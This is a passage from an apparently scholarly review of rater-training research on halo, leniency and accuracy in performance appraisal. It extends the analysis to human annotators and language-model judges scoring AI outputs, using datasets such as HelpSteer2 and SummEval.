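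In 1986 Latham, who had designed the 1975 workshop, attributed the bad results to demand characteristics and to training in inappropriate response sets. Demand characteristics are cues that reveal to participants what the researcher hopes to see. A student who has just spent an hour looking at desirable distributions can guess that the researcher wants scores like those. Bernardin and Pence had also blamed a response set for their result. Woehr and Huffcutt later found evidence for Latham's argument in their review.

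The argument about demand characteristics is a weaker defence of the training than it looks. Supervisors on a leniency course also learn what ratings their employer wants, and they have more reason than students to give them. If they lower their ratings to please the trainer, the course has still caused the change.

The second half of Latham's argument is more convincing, and the individual experiments fit it fairly well. The trainers in Bernardin and Pence's and Stamoulis's experiments prescribed a pattern of scores, and their students did worse than the control groups, though in Stamoulis's experiment the difference was significant only for differential accuracy. The clearest gains came from Fay and Latham's workshop and Thornton and Zorich's lecture on bias, both of which focused on how raters go wrong rather than on what their scores should look like. Borman's 1979 workshop was similar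 to Fay and Latham's but produced no gain. Hedge and Kavanagh's supervisors lost accuracy, which would fit the argument only if their course also prescribed a distribution.

The distinction between courses that only warn raters about errors and courses that prescribe a distribution of ratings rests on a handful of experiments sorted after their results were known, so the evidence for it is weak. But if it is right, the pooled average describes neither kind of course. For example, six equally large experiments might include four in which warnings alone raise accuracy by .4 of a standard deviation and two in which a prescribed distribution lowers it by .4. The average would be a gain of .13, which would mislead someone planning a course of the second kind.

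### Which courses count as error training

The average also depends on how the meta-analyst classifies the courses, which researchers disagree about. Bernardin (1978) and the 1975 workshop both appear in the literature as error training. Raczynski, however, describes the workshop as one of the first frame-of-reference protocols, because it showed trainees performances for which a particular rating pattern would be inaccurate and didn't discourage the pattern in general. He classes Borman's 1979 course as error training, although he notes that it closely resembled the workshop.

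Raczynski's view of the workshop has some merit. A trainee who sees why a candidate with impressive but irrelevant experience doesn't deserve a high mark learns a little about the standard as well as about halo. But the workshop didn't go through the dimensions of the job or describe work at each level of the scale, which are the main parts of training on the standards. If a meta-analyst reclassified the courses based on the workshop as training on the standards, error training would lose Fay and Latham's gain and its average would fall, even though no rater's scores had changed.

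Reviewers who don't pool the evidence can reach quite different conclusions. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports that error training has "virtually no effect" on accuracy, citing Borman's two experiments and Pulakos's. Those are reasonable examples of a null result, but the claim leaves out Fay and Latham's gain and Bernardin and Pence's loss. Raczynski writes that later research showed training on rating patterns to be detrimental. He also says that Pulakos's error-trained students were the least accurate of her four groups, but in her thesis the untrained students were less accurate on both measures. Her error training did some good, though less than the alternative, and his account makes it look harmful. *Beyond rating accuracy* is closer to the evidence in saying that error training had produced "inconsistent results".

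### How much the pooled result can support

Only about nine of the published experiments described so far measured accuracy after error training, so any pooled estimate rests on a small number of raters. Nine experiments with 25 trained and 25 untrained raters each would include 450 in total. Even if all nine had tested the same course in the same way, the average $d$ would be uncertain by almost .2 in either direction.

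More importantly, the studies tested different courses. If the true effect of error training averaged .3 but varied between courses with a standard deviation of .4, nearly a quarter of the courses would still make their trainees less accurate. Error training can therefore improve accuracy on average even if a particular course lowers it. An employer mostly wants to know about the particular course on offer, and the content of that course is a better guide than the average.

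More recent evidence adds little on error training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies, but their update concerns frame-of-reference training. They confirmed that this training improves accuracy and found that the size of the gain depends on the accuracy measure, with some of the largest gains on Borman's correlational measure.

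The choice of accuracy measure matters even more when a course improves one kind of accuracy and worsens another. Stamoulis's error-trained students were the most accurate group on elevation but did worse than the control group on differential accuracy. A meta-analyst who averaged these two components into one figure for "accuracy" could report roughly no effect. That would hide that the course might suit an organisation that needs the right overall level of marks, but not one that gives employees feedback on their strengths.

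Splitting accuracy into Cronbach's four components solves only part of this problem. The Virginia Tech thesis *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* concluded that in many cases the components themselves obscure patterns in the ratings. It also suggests that variability training may be best suited to rating average performers for administrative purposes. Because each component averages over all the ratees, a gain in rating average performers could be hard to see.

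Pooling can even out chance differences between studies, such as a lenient sample in one and a harsh sample in another, but not a bias that the studies share. In several of the experiments, students' ratings served as the criterion, so any bias common to those students could make the pooled effect of training too high or too low.

Most of the raters were also students who watched strangers on tape and had nothing to gain or lose from the marks they gave. Heneman used 87 working supervisors, but such experiments are rare. This could matter because a supervisor's illusory impression of an employee may come from liking or disliking the person, and raters have no such relationship with a stranger on tape. In a field study published in 1986, Tsui and Barry found that raters who liked a ratee were the most lenient and those who disliked one were the most severe. Both groups showed more halo than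 raters with neutral feelings. However, the neutral raters had the narrowest range of scores, so removing feelings might make raters distinguish less between better and worse employees.

Tsui and Barry measured rating errors but not accuracy, so the well-liked employees may have been better at their jobs. Judge and Ferris (1993) tested that explanation and rejected it, concluding that liking directly influences ratings, though they had no true scores either. Wayne and Liden (1995) followed supervisors and subordinates over time and found no link between liking and ratings. They suggested that earlier studies had found one because those studies measured liking and ratings at the same time.

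If liking does distort ratings at work, training has more illusory halo to remove there than in most laboratory experiments, and the pooled result could understate the benefit of a good warning. But supervisors who rate a friend too high may know what rating the friend deserves. In that case, a course that explains leniency would have no error of judgment to correct.

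## Evidence on what raters do differently after error training

An accuracy score shows whether a course helped, but not how trainees used its advice. Researchers have offered four explanations for the poor results. Trainees may learn a new response set and apply it to everybody. They may focus on the scores they give instead of the work, or produce the pattern of scores the trainer seems to want. Or they may still not know what poor, average and good work looks like, because the course never taught it. More than one explanation can apply to the same rater.

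### A new response set

Pulakos traces the response-set idea to Landy and Farr's 1980 review and Wherry's 1952 report for the US Army. They suggested that training on the distribution of ratings merely gives raters a new habit. The ratings then have lower averages and lower correlations between dimensions, but they may also be less accurate, because the original high averages and correlations may have been right. Bernardin and Buckley took up this argument in 1981 when they proposed frame-of-reference training. As Stamoulis summarises it, training on leniency teaches raters to give low scores, and training on halo teaches them to give scores that are uncorrelated across dimensions.

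In the experiments, scores tend to move the way the trainer recommends. Bernardin and Pence's trainees gave lower ratings after a lesson that discouraged high averages. Pulakos's trainer warned against harshness as well as leniency, and the students' averages did not fall. In 1978, Bernardin also found that students who did better on a test about rating errors showed fewer of those errors in their own ratings. He concluded that people who can identify the errors are more careful to avoid them. But the same correlation would appear if the better students had only learned which patterns of scores to avoid.

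Error training doesn't always reduce halo. A short lecture reduced it among the insurance managers Borman studied, but Pulakos cites a 1978 study by Vance, Kuhnert and Farr in which lectures to student raters did not, and a 1979 study by Warmke and Billings in which two-hour discussion groups did not either.

It is also unclear whether trained raters spread their scores regardless of what they see. In Pulakos's study, the error-trained students' scores correlated more strongly with the true scores than the untrained students' did. Spreading scores at random should have weakened that correlation, so at least some of the added spread followed real differences in the managers' performance.

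Her tapes made this easy, however. At least five of the six managers students rated after the training had a gap of nearly two points or more between their best and worst dimensions, and three had a gap of about three points or more. A student who spread every manager's scores across dimensions would seldom have been wrong to do so. The uniformly poor manager on the second practice tape would have been a much better test, but the students' ratings of him did not count towards the results.

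A new habit should also do the most harm to raters who already judged well. Stamoulis found no such pattern in accuracy and only some support for it in reliability (how consistent the ratings were), but his sorting of the raters was unstable, so neither result is strong evidence.

### Attention to one's own scores

By the late 1970s some researchers had become less interested in rating errors than in how raters take in and use information. According to the National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991), Landy and Farr first described this shift, and they and later writers argued that the search for errors had reached diminishing returns. In 1981 Feldman divided a rater's task into four interacting processes: noticing relevant information, sorting and storing it, recalling it, and combining it into a judgment.

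Pulakos used Feldman's model to argue that error training interferes with the first process because trainees monitor their own ratings for errors when they should be observing the ratee, especially if the trainer has spent the session on drawings of rating distributions. She cites laboratory work on divided attention. In experiments by Treisman and colleagues, students heard a different list of digits in each ear, attended to one list, and were asked to tap the desk whenever they heard a letter in either. They caught about 80% of the letters in the ear they were attending to and about 23% in the other. A rater who is wondering whether they have given too many 4s might similarly miss what a manager says.

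Pulakos warns that these tasks were far simpler than judging a manager. In her own study, students also rated each tape only after it had finished, so they could have watched first and tried to avoid halo later, although the trainer told them to keep the errors in mind while watching.

There is better evidence that divided attention harms ratings of work. In *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes* (Cotten, 2004), students rated a professor's performance, and those who had to do several things at once were less accurate. But Cotten's students did not learn about rating errors, and an assigned extra task probably takes up more attention than worrying about one's ratings. Thornton and Zorich's result points the other way. If a lecture on bias distracted their students, they should have missed events, but they recorded more. However, those students had no ratings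 to monitor.

In Pulakos's study, several students in the group that learned both the errors and the standards told her they had deliberately spread out their ratings to "avoid the errors", although they would have preferred to rate certain managers more uniformly.

These remarks don't fit the attention explanation well, though she offers them in support of it. A student who would have preferred to give uniform ratings had evidently watched the manager and reached a judgment, then reported a different one. The students had also discussed each dimension and practiced with the standards, so ignorance of the scale is not an obvious explanation either. The students describe something closer to following a rule about scores.

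The remarks are anecdotal. Pulakos gives no count, and she did not check whether the students who made them were less accurate than the rest. Since most of the managers really were uneven in their performance, some of these students may have moved their ratings closer to the true scores.

### Giving the trainer what the trainer wants

Bernardin and Buckley thought demand effects could be especially strong in error training because its purpose is so obvious to trainees. Pulakos's script supports this view. At the end of the session, the trainer tells the students to try the suggested strategies when they rate the next six managers, and says that someone will evaluate how well they did and tell them in class.

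Pulakos replies that her students could not have known the purpose of the research. The trainer followed the scripts closely, nobody discussed the hypotheses until the end, and the students agreed not to talk about their sessions. More interestingly, she argues that if trainees change their ratings in the way the course taught, demand effects seem "inseparable from a successful training intervention".

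That is true of the spread of scores, which the course set out to change. But a trainee who decides that their first impression of a manager was too simple can give the same scores on the day as one who still believes it but writes down something else. Only the second has a reason to go back to the old ratings once nobody from the course is looking, and the students who spoke to Pulakos sound like the second kind.

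Little evidence exists on whether the effect lasts after training ends. Latham and colleagues still found an advantage when they tested managers six months after a workshop, so the managers had learned more than how to please the trainer. But the workshop had taught them to ignore misleading information, and the study did not test whether trainees keep spreading out their scores.

Trainees may also defer to the trainer about what counts as good performance. Cotten first asked 130 business students to list what effective and ineffective professors do. For each of five dimensions, she then chose at least one behaviour that students thought ineffective and taught trainees that it was effective, citing educational research that did not exist. Trained students shifted their idea of a good professor towards the trainer's version more than the control groups did.

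Cotten set out to show that training can change people's standards, and succeeded. But trainees may accept even invented standards, so this kind of training is only as good as the standards it teaches. Its advantage over teaching a rule about how to spread scores, which trainees can follow without watching anyone, is that the standards concern what the ratee did. Trainees who defer to the trainer therefore still give different scores to ratees who behave differently.

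### Not knowing what a 3 or a 6 looks like

Bernardin and Buckley argued that raters have their own theories of what makes someone effective, so one rater approves of behaviour that another marks down. Stamoulis describes two ways such a rater can go wrong, which Hauenstein and Foti proposed in 1989. The rater may consistently overestimate or underestimate certain behaviours, or may not see which behaviours go together. A warning about leniency can partly correct a rater who overestimates, but a warning about halo doesn't help a rater who can't see which behaviours go together, and may make things worse by leading the rater to think that behaviours shouldn't go together.

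On this account, error training fails because trainees finish it with the same standards they brought. Pulakos's error-trained students had written standards, since the rating form they used for both practice tapes described high, average and low performance on each dimension. She suggests that giving people a form may not be enough to change how they think, because they tend to keep using the categories they already know. That would explain why forms with detailed behavioural descriptions have not generally worked better than simpler ones.

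Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback*, tried to find out which part of the training matters. They randomly assigned 99 students to frame-of-reference training, a similar course in which an expert also thought aloud while rating, or basic instructions on the forms. In each group, students rated zero, one or three practice tapes. The next day they rated seven taped role-plays on problem analysis, problem solution and sensitivity. Frame-of-reference training gave the most accurate ratings, and practice with feedback made no reliable difference.

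This suggests that trainees benefit from the explanation of the dimensions and levels, with or without practice. However, frame-of-reference training took about three and a half hours and the basic instructions took half an hour, so the extra time may account for some of the benefit. With 33 students at each level of practice, the experiment could detect only a fairly large benefit from practice, which may be why it conflicts with Hauenstein and McCusker's finding that practice helps.

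Cesare and Dickinson cite four studies that did not show a consistent benefit from frame-of-reference training. *The Effect of Ability and Motivation on the Accuracy of Performance Evaluation* reports an experiment with tapes of six job recruiters, in which neither the raters' ability nor their motivation significantly affected accuracy. It concludes that training rarely alters ability and that short courses probably work by motivating people. Heneman concluded instead that trainers should build skill because raters are already motivated. Roch and colleagues found pooled gains from frame-of-reference training, which favour Heneman's view, and one null result does not weigh much against those gains.

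Untrained raters lack the same knowledge, however, so if missing knowledge were the only problem, error training would make no difference. Missing knowledge can explain why Stamoulis's students lost differential accuracy only if the instruction to give everyone some high and some low scores also did harm.

### How well the evidence supports each explanation

The missing-knowledge explanation has the best support, because it is the only one backed by randomised experiments in which researchers gave raters the missing knowledge and accuracy usually rose. It explains why error training does not help much.

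The response-set explanation describes well how scores change after training, and it is the most plausible reason for the losses of accuracy where they occurred. But the evidence for it consists mostly of group averages, and nobody has shown that trained raters give different scores on different dimensions when the ratee performs at the same level on all of them.

Pulakos's students also did not all seem to pick up the same habit. The spread of scores varied about twice as much among those who learned only about errors as among untrained students.

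Demand effects rank third. The students' remarks are more direct evidence for them than any we have for a lasting habit, but those remarks come from a few people in one experiment. Attention ranks last because the evidence for it comes from simpler tasks and Thornton and Zorich's result counts against it.

### A test with flat and uneven work

A better experiment would include some ratees whose true performance is about the same on every dimension and others whose true performance is uneven. If error training teaches raters to see real differences, it should add spread only to their ratings of the uneven ratees, but if it teaches them a response set, it should add spread to their ratings of both groups.

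Accuracy depends greatly on the mix of ratees. In an invented example, untrained raters notice only half of each real difference between dimensions and also imagine a few small differences that don't exist. Training leads them to double every difference they see.

| | True scores | Untrained raters | Average gap | Trained raters | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven ratee | 3, 6, 5, 7, 4 | 4, 5.5, 5, 6, 4.5 | .6 | 3, 6, 5, 7, 4 | 0 |
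| Flat ratee | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5.5, 5, 4.5, 5 | .2 | 5, 6, 5, 4, 5 | .4 |

If half the ratees have flat profiles, training halves the average error, from .4 to .2. If three-quarters do, trained and untrained raters both average .3, and training appears to make no difference. If all of them do, training doubles the error, from .2 to .4. The raters behave the same way in all three cases. This could explain some of the disagreement between the experiments, since researchers used different tapes with different profiles.

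The flat ratees should include some who are good at everything, some who are average and some who are poor. A habit of marking low would then show up as lower scores even for people who deserved a 2. Further measures would help to separate the explanations that predict the same spread:

| If trained raters mainly… | Ratings of flat work | Ratings of uneven work | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
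| have learned a response set | More spread | More spread | The effect remains when ratings are anonymous |
| attend to their own scores | Noisier | Noisier | They recognise fewer of the things the ratee did |
| respond to demand | More spread | More spread | The effect shrinks when the trainer will not see the ratings |
| lack the standards | Little change | Little change | Accuracy rises once they learn the standards |
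| have learned to judge better | No added spread | Closer to the true profile | Accuracy rises without further training |

To measure what raters noticed, researchers could copy Cesare and Dickinson, who gave raters a checklist of behaviours and scored it with a statistic from signal detection theory. It compares how often a rater ticks things that happened (hits) with how often they tick things that did not (false alarms):

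$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A rater with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 1.7. A rater who ticks more behaviours, with 90% hits and 33% false alarms, has about the same $d'$ because the two are about equally good at telling what happened. If error training distracted the first rater and the rates became 70% and 30%, $d'$ would fall to about 1.0. Cesare and Dickinson also asked raters, before and after training, to match behaviours to dimensions and judge how good each behaviour was. That test would show directly whether error-trained raters lack the standards.

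Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Murphy and Reynolds varied the amount of true halo but did not train raters to avoid halo. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* used performances with finer distinctions, but it compared frame-of-reference training with variability training.

Two studies come closest to testing what happens when raters are told to keep the dimensions apart. Borman's 1975 lecture had weak and uneven effects on accuracy, and Stamoulis's students became worse than controls at identifying which people were strong on which dimensions. But both trainers warned against a pattern of scores. Asking raters to judge each dimension on its own evidence is a different instruction, because a rater can follow it and still give someone a 6 on all five dimensions. An experiment could test whether the wording matters by giving each instruction to a different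 group and having both groups rate some people who perform at the same level on every dimension and others whose performance varies.

Essays or written case descriptions would suit the experiment better than tapes because a writer can change one dimension by rewriting one paragraph. Raters would need to score both kinds of work, and the researchers would have to check that untrained raters can tell the two kinds apart. Each group would need about 64 raters to give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Four groups would need about 256 raters, more than twice as many as Pulakos had.

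## Observed ratings of AI outputs: halo, leniency and central tendency

AI developers have annotators score a model's written answers on several dimensions, much as employers collect ratings of staff. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company Nvidia did this. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored two answers to each of some 10,000 prompts on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using a scale from 0 to 4. Nvidia then used the scores to train a *reward model*, which predicts the scores people would give. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, so a habit shared by the annotators can end up in the chatbot.

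Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use language models as judges. The model receives the question, the answer and a written description of each dimension, and returns scores. Developers use these scores to rank competing systems or, as with human ratings, to train new ones.

### Correctness and helpfulness in human ratings

HelpSteer2 uses the same five dimensions as *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier Nvidia dataset. For each dimension other than helpfulness, the table gives its correlation with helpfulness and its average score out of 4.

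| Dimension | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Mean, HelpSteer | Mean, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .85 | .94 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| Coherence | .63 | .50 | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Complexity | .24 | .18 | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| Verbosity | .26 | .06 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 correlate at .94, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the answers themselves. They argue that because nearly all the answers are coherent, correctness matters more in deciding which ones are helpful. A psychologist in the 1970s would have attributed the correlation to halo.

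Accurate ratings of correctness and helpfulness must correlate to some extent, because a person who asks for the dose of a medicine and gets the wrong one has not been helped. Suppose 70% of answers are right and deserve a 4 for correctness, and that half of these deserve a 3 for helpfulness and half a 4. The other 30% deserve a 1 for correctness and, in equal numbers, a 0, 1 or 2 for helpfulness. A perfectly accurate rater's scores for the two would then correlate at .88. These invented numbers give helpfulness a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1.30, close to the 2.87 and 1.27 in HelpSteer2.

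The agreement between annotators suggests that the true correlation between helpfulness and correctness is somewhat below the published .94. In the final data, two annotators' helpfulness scores agreed at .79 on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If that figure behaves like a correlation, the average of three annotators' scores would correlate at about .92 with the average of another three. So if the published .94 compares averages of three, a panel's helpfulness scores matched its own correctness scores slightly better than they would have matched another panel's helpfulness scores. By the algebra in the theory section, this happens only when errors that a panel repeats across dimensions outweigh the real differences between those dimensions. This is weak evidence, because the margin is narrow and kappa often runs a little below the correlation.

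Even if it is right, the annotators may not have let a general impression influence their scores. An annotator who misses a factual mistake will overrate the answer on correctness and, because they think it is correct, on helpfulness too. This counts as illusory halo in the algebra, but advice to keep the dimensions apart wouldn't remove it, because the annotator needs to check the fact.

HelpSteer2 has no outside criterion for separating the two kinds of halo, only a consensus among annotators that Nvidia and its contractor worked hard to produce. They clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, which resembles training on the standards. They also kept the three annotations that agreed best for each response and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. About half of the annotations were excluded, and agreement on helpfulness rose from .47 to .79. This filtering would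 remove a careless annotator's ratings but not the effect of an impression that most annotators share.

The change between the two datasets is also hard to interpret, because HelpSteer used one annotator per answer, while HelpSteer2 used at least three, with stronger models and more conversational prompts. Coherence is the easiest dimension to interpret. If the scores are whole numbers, its mean of 3.64 out of 4 implies that at least 64% of answers got the top mark, since every other answer lost at least a point. Coherence then can't predict much, because most answers get the same score.

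Nvidia's 2025 release, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, records which answer annotators preferred and why. Words related to helpfulness appear in 16.5% of the written reasons, against 39.2% in an earlier set based on HelpSteer2. The earlier reasons were more than twice as long, so these percentages partly reflect how much people wrote and are an imperfect guide to what drove their ratings.

### High correlations between a judge's scores

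Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found correlations about as high as HelpSteer2's and drew the opposite conclusion. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers to 500 difficult user questions with a baseline model's answers. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of dimensions had rank correlations above .93. They call this "severe dimensionality collapse" and attribute it to the judges' inability to tell the dimensions apart.

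This is the clearest case in the AI literature of researchers calling a high correlation an error without a criterion. They had no expert scores for the five dimensions, and a strong model's answers may really be more correct, more complete and better written than a weak one's. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a more complete answer is usually less concise and it is hard to see why safety should track style so closely. But this reasoning relies only on what the dimensions mean, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the .93 correlation is illusory.

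A single general impression also doesn't explain everything in their data. If one impression determined all the scores, the five dimension scores should predict the judge's overall verdict almost perfectly. They explained about 74% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about a tenth of the variance in DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts when it ran without its reasoning step.

Comparing the model's scores with people's scores for the same texts is better. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, compared GPT-3.5 with human experts on SummEval, a collection of news summaries scored for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. Most of the correlations between dimensions were significantly higher in the model's scores than in the experts'. The comparison treats the experts' correlations as the true ones, which is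 reasonable if the experts' scores had little halo.

Comparisons of halo between LLM judges and human raters can mislead. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is a pre-registered study of student essays rather than AI outputs. Because raw correlations include true halo, the study used a statistical model to remove each essay's quality and each rater's severity, then correlated the remaining variation in scores. Twelve judges averaged .26 on Portuguese essays, against .15 for trained people scoring English ones, so the judges seemed to have more halo. The result reversed when judges and people scored the same English essays on the same dimensions. The median judge had .19 on one set, against .36 and .47 for the two human raters, and .37 on the other, against .53 and .59.

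The human raters' halo estimates were between .00 and .26 before Sunkavalli analysed them together with the judges. The estimates then changed although the raters' scores had not, so the measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. He regards the question as unresolved.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, compare how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores in two groups of texts, instead of comparing correlations between dimensions. They use the human scores to sort texts into flat ones, whose score on the dimension in question is close to their scores on the others, and uneven ones, where it is not. They do this separately at each level of the human score, so that both groups contain the same mix of good and bad texts. A judge whose fluency scores depend partly on relevance will do worst on texts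 that are fluent but irrelevant, so its accuracy should drop in the uneven group.

Ten models rated news summaries, review summaries, chatbot replies and stories, on 18 dimensions in total. Every model was significantly less accurate for uneven texts on some dimensions. GPT-5.4 mini, the best judge overall, had a significant gap on 13 of the 18. On SummEval, its correlation with the human scores was about .20 lower for uneven texts. Larger models generally agreed better with people but didn't reliably have smaller gaps.

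To check the method, Li and Chaturvedi also ran it on a scoring program that breaks a summary into separate claims and tests each one against the source, so fluency should have little effect on its scores. The program showed no significant gap, which supports the method. They also found that human annotators agreed about equally well on flat and uneven texts, and inferred that halo had not distorted the human scores much. Agreement doesn't rule out halo, since annotators who share an impression also agree, but it does make it less likely that the gap comes from careless human scoring of the uneven texts.

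### Editing one dimension at a time

Researchers can control the true scores more directly by changing the text. This is the written equivalent of Borman's scripts.

1. Take an answer and score it on every dimension.
2. Change only what is needed to damage one dimension. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which uses such edits to test scoring rubrics rather than halo, removes required information, alters a fact, breaks a formatting rule or leaves out a safety warning.
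3. Check the edited answer on every dimension again, and keep it only if the intended one changed and the rest did not. *From Structure to Validity* kept 1,498 edits from 1,500 attempts when each edit targeted one requirement.
4. Have the judge score the original and the edited answer separately, on all dimensions.
5. Average the change over many answers. The fall on the edited dimension shows whether the judge responds to the flaw. Any fall on the other dimensions is error, because their true scores did not move.

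Averaging removes most of the random noise, so the drop in ratings on the untouched dimensions measures illusory halo, no matter how closely the dimensions are related in ordinary answers.

Hu and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 texts. They designed 18 kinds of edit and had GPT-4 write them, guided by their own handmade examples. Forty annotators then judged which dimensions each kind of edit should affect. When they had detailed definitions of the dimensions, 94.4% of their judgments matched the researchers' expectations. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell for four of the edits, on what appears to be a five-point scale.

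| Edit | Dimension it should lower | Fall on that dimension | Fall on coherence | Fall on simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that contradicts the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.91 | 2.54 |
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| An invented extra sentence | Non-hallucination | 1.01 | .00 | .17 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | .15 | .15 | .06 |

A contradicted fact lowered the coherence score by almost 80% as much as the non-contradiction score, although the sentences fitted together as well as before. Spelling mistakes affected other scores about a third as much, and the invented sentence hardly affected them. Shuffled sentences barely lowered even the coherence score, so the judge also missed flaws it should have penalised. The amount of halo a researcher finds therefore depends on which flaws the texts contain, just as it depended on the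 tapes in the experiments on managers.

GPT-4 responded better to the intended flaws but was worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Both models are now several generations old. Li and Chaturvedi's results make it likely that the problem persists in some form, but don't show whether a newer judge would make the same mistakes about contradictions.

These edits may provoke more halo than ordinary answers do, because a planted contradiction is a conspicuous flaw, like the misleading passages in Fay and Latham's tapes. The edits also only made texts worse, so they can't show whether a judge whose scores all fall after a serious mistake would also raise them all for an unusually elegant sentence.

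Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, tested another common inference, that a judge weighs the individual traits to reach its overall score if its trait scores predict that score. Across four models, three prompts and four datasets, the trait scores predicted the overall score quite well ($R^2$ between .755 and .934). But when they degraded single traits, the scores did not change as weighing would predict. The traits' order of importance also had almost no relation to the order in human ratings (a rank correlation between −.07 and .20).

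A judge's verdict can also have little to do with the answer it is grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) drew 500 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with written grading criteria, chose one criterion for each, and rewrote each response to reverse the correct verdict on that criterion. The judge's verdict reversed in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs of original and rewritten responses. Random verdicts would have reversed in about half the pairs, so the judge's verdicts were stable for reasons that had little to do with the response. The paper acknowledges that ambiguous criteria or faulty rewrites may explain part of this result. If the grading criterion itself suggests a verdict, a low correlation between dimensions would not show that the judge had examined each one.

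For some dimensions, a computer program can determine the true score. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, to study whether judges favour their own outputs. The same data could be used to test for halo, by checking whether a judge is more likely to say an answer meets a word limit when the answer is good in other ways. No such program exists for helpfulness or clarity, so this would test only some of the dimensions developers ask judges to score.

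Researchers have begun to design evaluations to limit halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly has judges score each criterion separately, and cites Thorndike's 1920 paper and Cooper's review among its reasons.

### Judges that mark high and judges that mark low

Leniency is easier to measure than halo when experts have scored the same answers. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five model judges with human subject experts, and four of the five gave higher scores than the experts. The exception, GPT-5.4, averaged 1.1% below them. It was the most accurate judge, but its typical gap from the expert score was still 10.2 percentage points. Grok 4.3 was the least lenient of the other four, averaging 2.0% above the experts, because its high and low errors mostly cancelled out. It had the largest typical gap, 13.0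 points.

On Sunkavalli's essays, eleven of the twelve judges were severe rather than lenient. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice answers for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with reference scores from correction websites. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges ranged from 30 points above the reference to 189 below it. All twelve correlated with the reference at between .47 and .56, so correlational accuracy barely reflected the 219-point difference between the most lenient and most severe judges. Severity can also change between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

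*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) found that an LLM judge rated search results more generously than people did, but was equally generous to every search system. Its ranking of the systems therefore almost exactly matched the human one, with a rank correlation of .99.

Without a criterion, average marks are easy to misread. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had twelve AI agents score one another and found that higher-ranked agents gave lower marks (a correlation of −.685). The paper warns that this doesn't show stricter judges are more accurate. The correlation also doesn't show that better agents are stricter, because each agent scores only the others, so the best agent never scores the best answers, which are its own. If all twelve agents were perfectly accurate, the correlation would be exactly −1, even though their average marks would differ very little.

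### Bunching at the top and in the middle

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges avoided the ends of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found instead that scores clustered near the top. Both patterns can occur on the same texts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports how often people and several models gave each score from 1 to 5 on SummEval. The means below are calculated from those shares.

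| Rater | Most common fluency score | Mean fluency | Most common relevance score | Mean relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 (88%) | 4.76 | 4 (44%) | 3.79 |
| Llama-3.1 | 4 (34%) | 3.02 | 4 (41%) | 3.61 |
| Mistral-v3 | 4 (59%) | 4.33 | 5 (95%) | 4.94 |
| Gemini-Flash | 3 (54%) | 3.11 | 3 (53%) | 2.66 |
| Gemini-Pro | 3 (77%) | 2.91 | 3 (61%) | 2.95 |

People gave 88% of summaries the top score for fluency and 89% the top score for consistency with the source. Many of those scores were probably deserved, because summaries by neural networks are usually fluent. Gemini-Pro scored more severely than people did and bunched its scores more in the middle of the scale. Mistral-v3 gave nearly every summary full marks for relevance, though people rated some as more relevant than others.

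The judges also disagreed with people about which dimension the summaries were better on. Cronbach called accuracy in this kind of judgment stereotype accuracy. People rated fluency about a point higher than relevance, while Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v3 rated relevance more than half a point higher than fluency. Gemini-Pro rated the two almost equally.

Bunched ratings can also be correct. In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025), a model judge gave every conversation a 5 for being non-toxic, which was close to the human average of 4.70. Because the judge's scores never varied, their correlation with the human scores was impossible to calculate, as with rater R in the first section. *Play Favorites* (2025) similarly attributes part of the variation in judges' agreement with people to very unbalanced ratings on dimensions such as conciseness.

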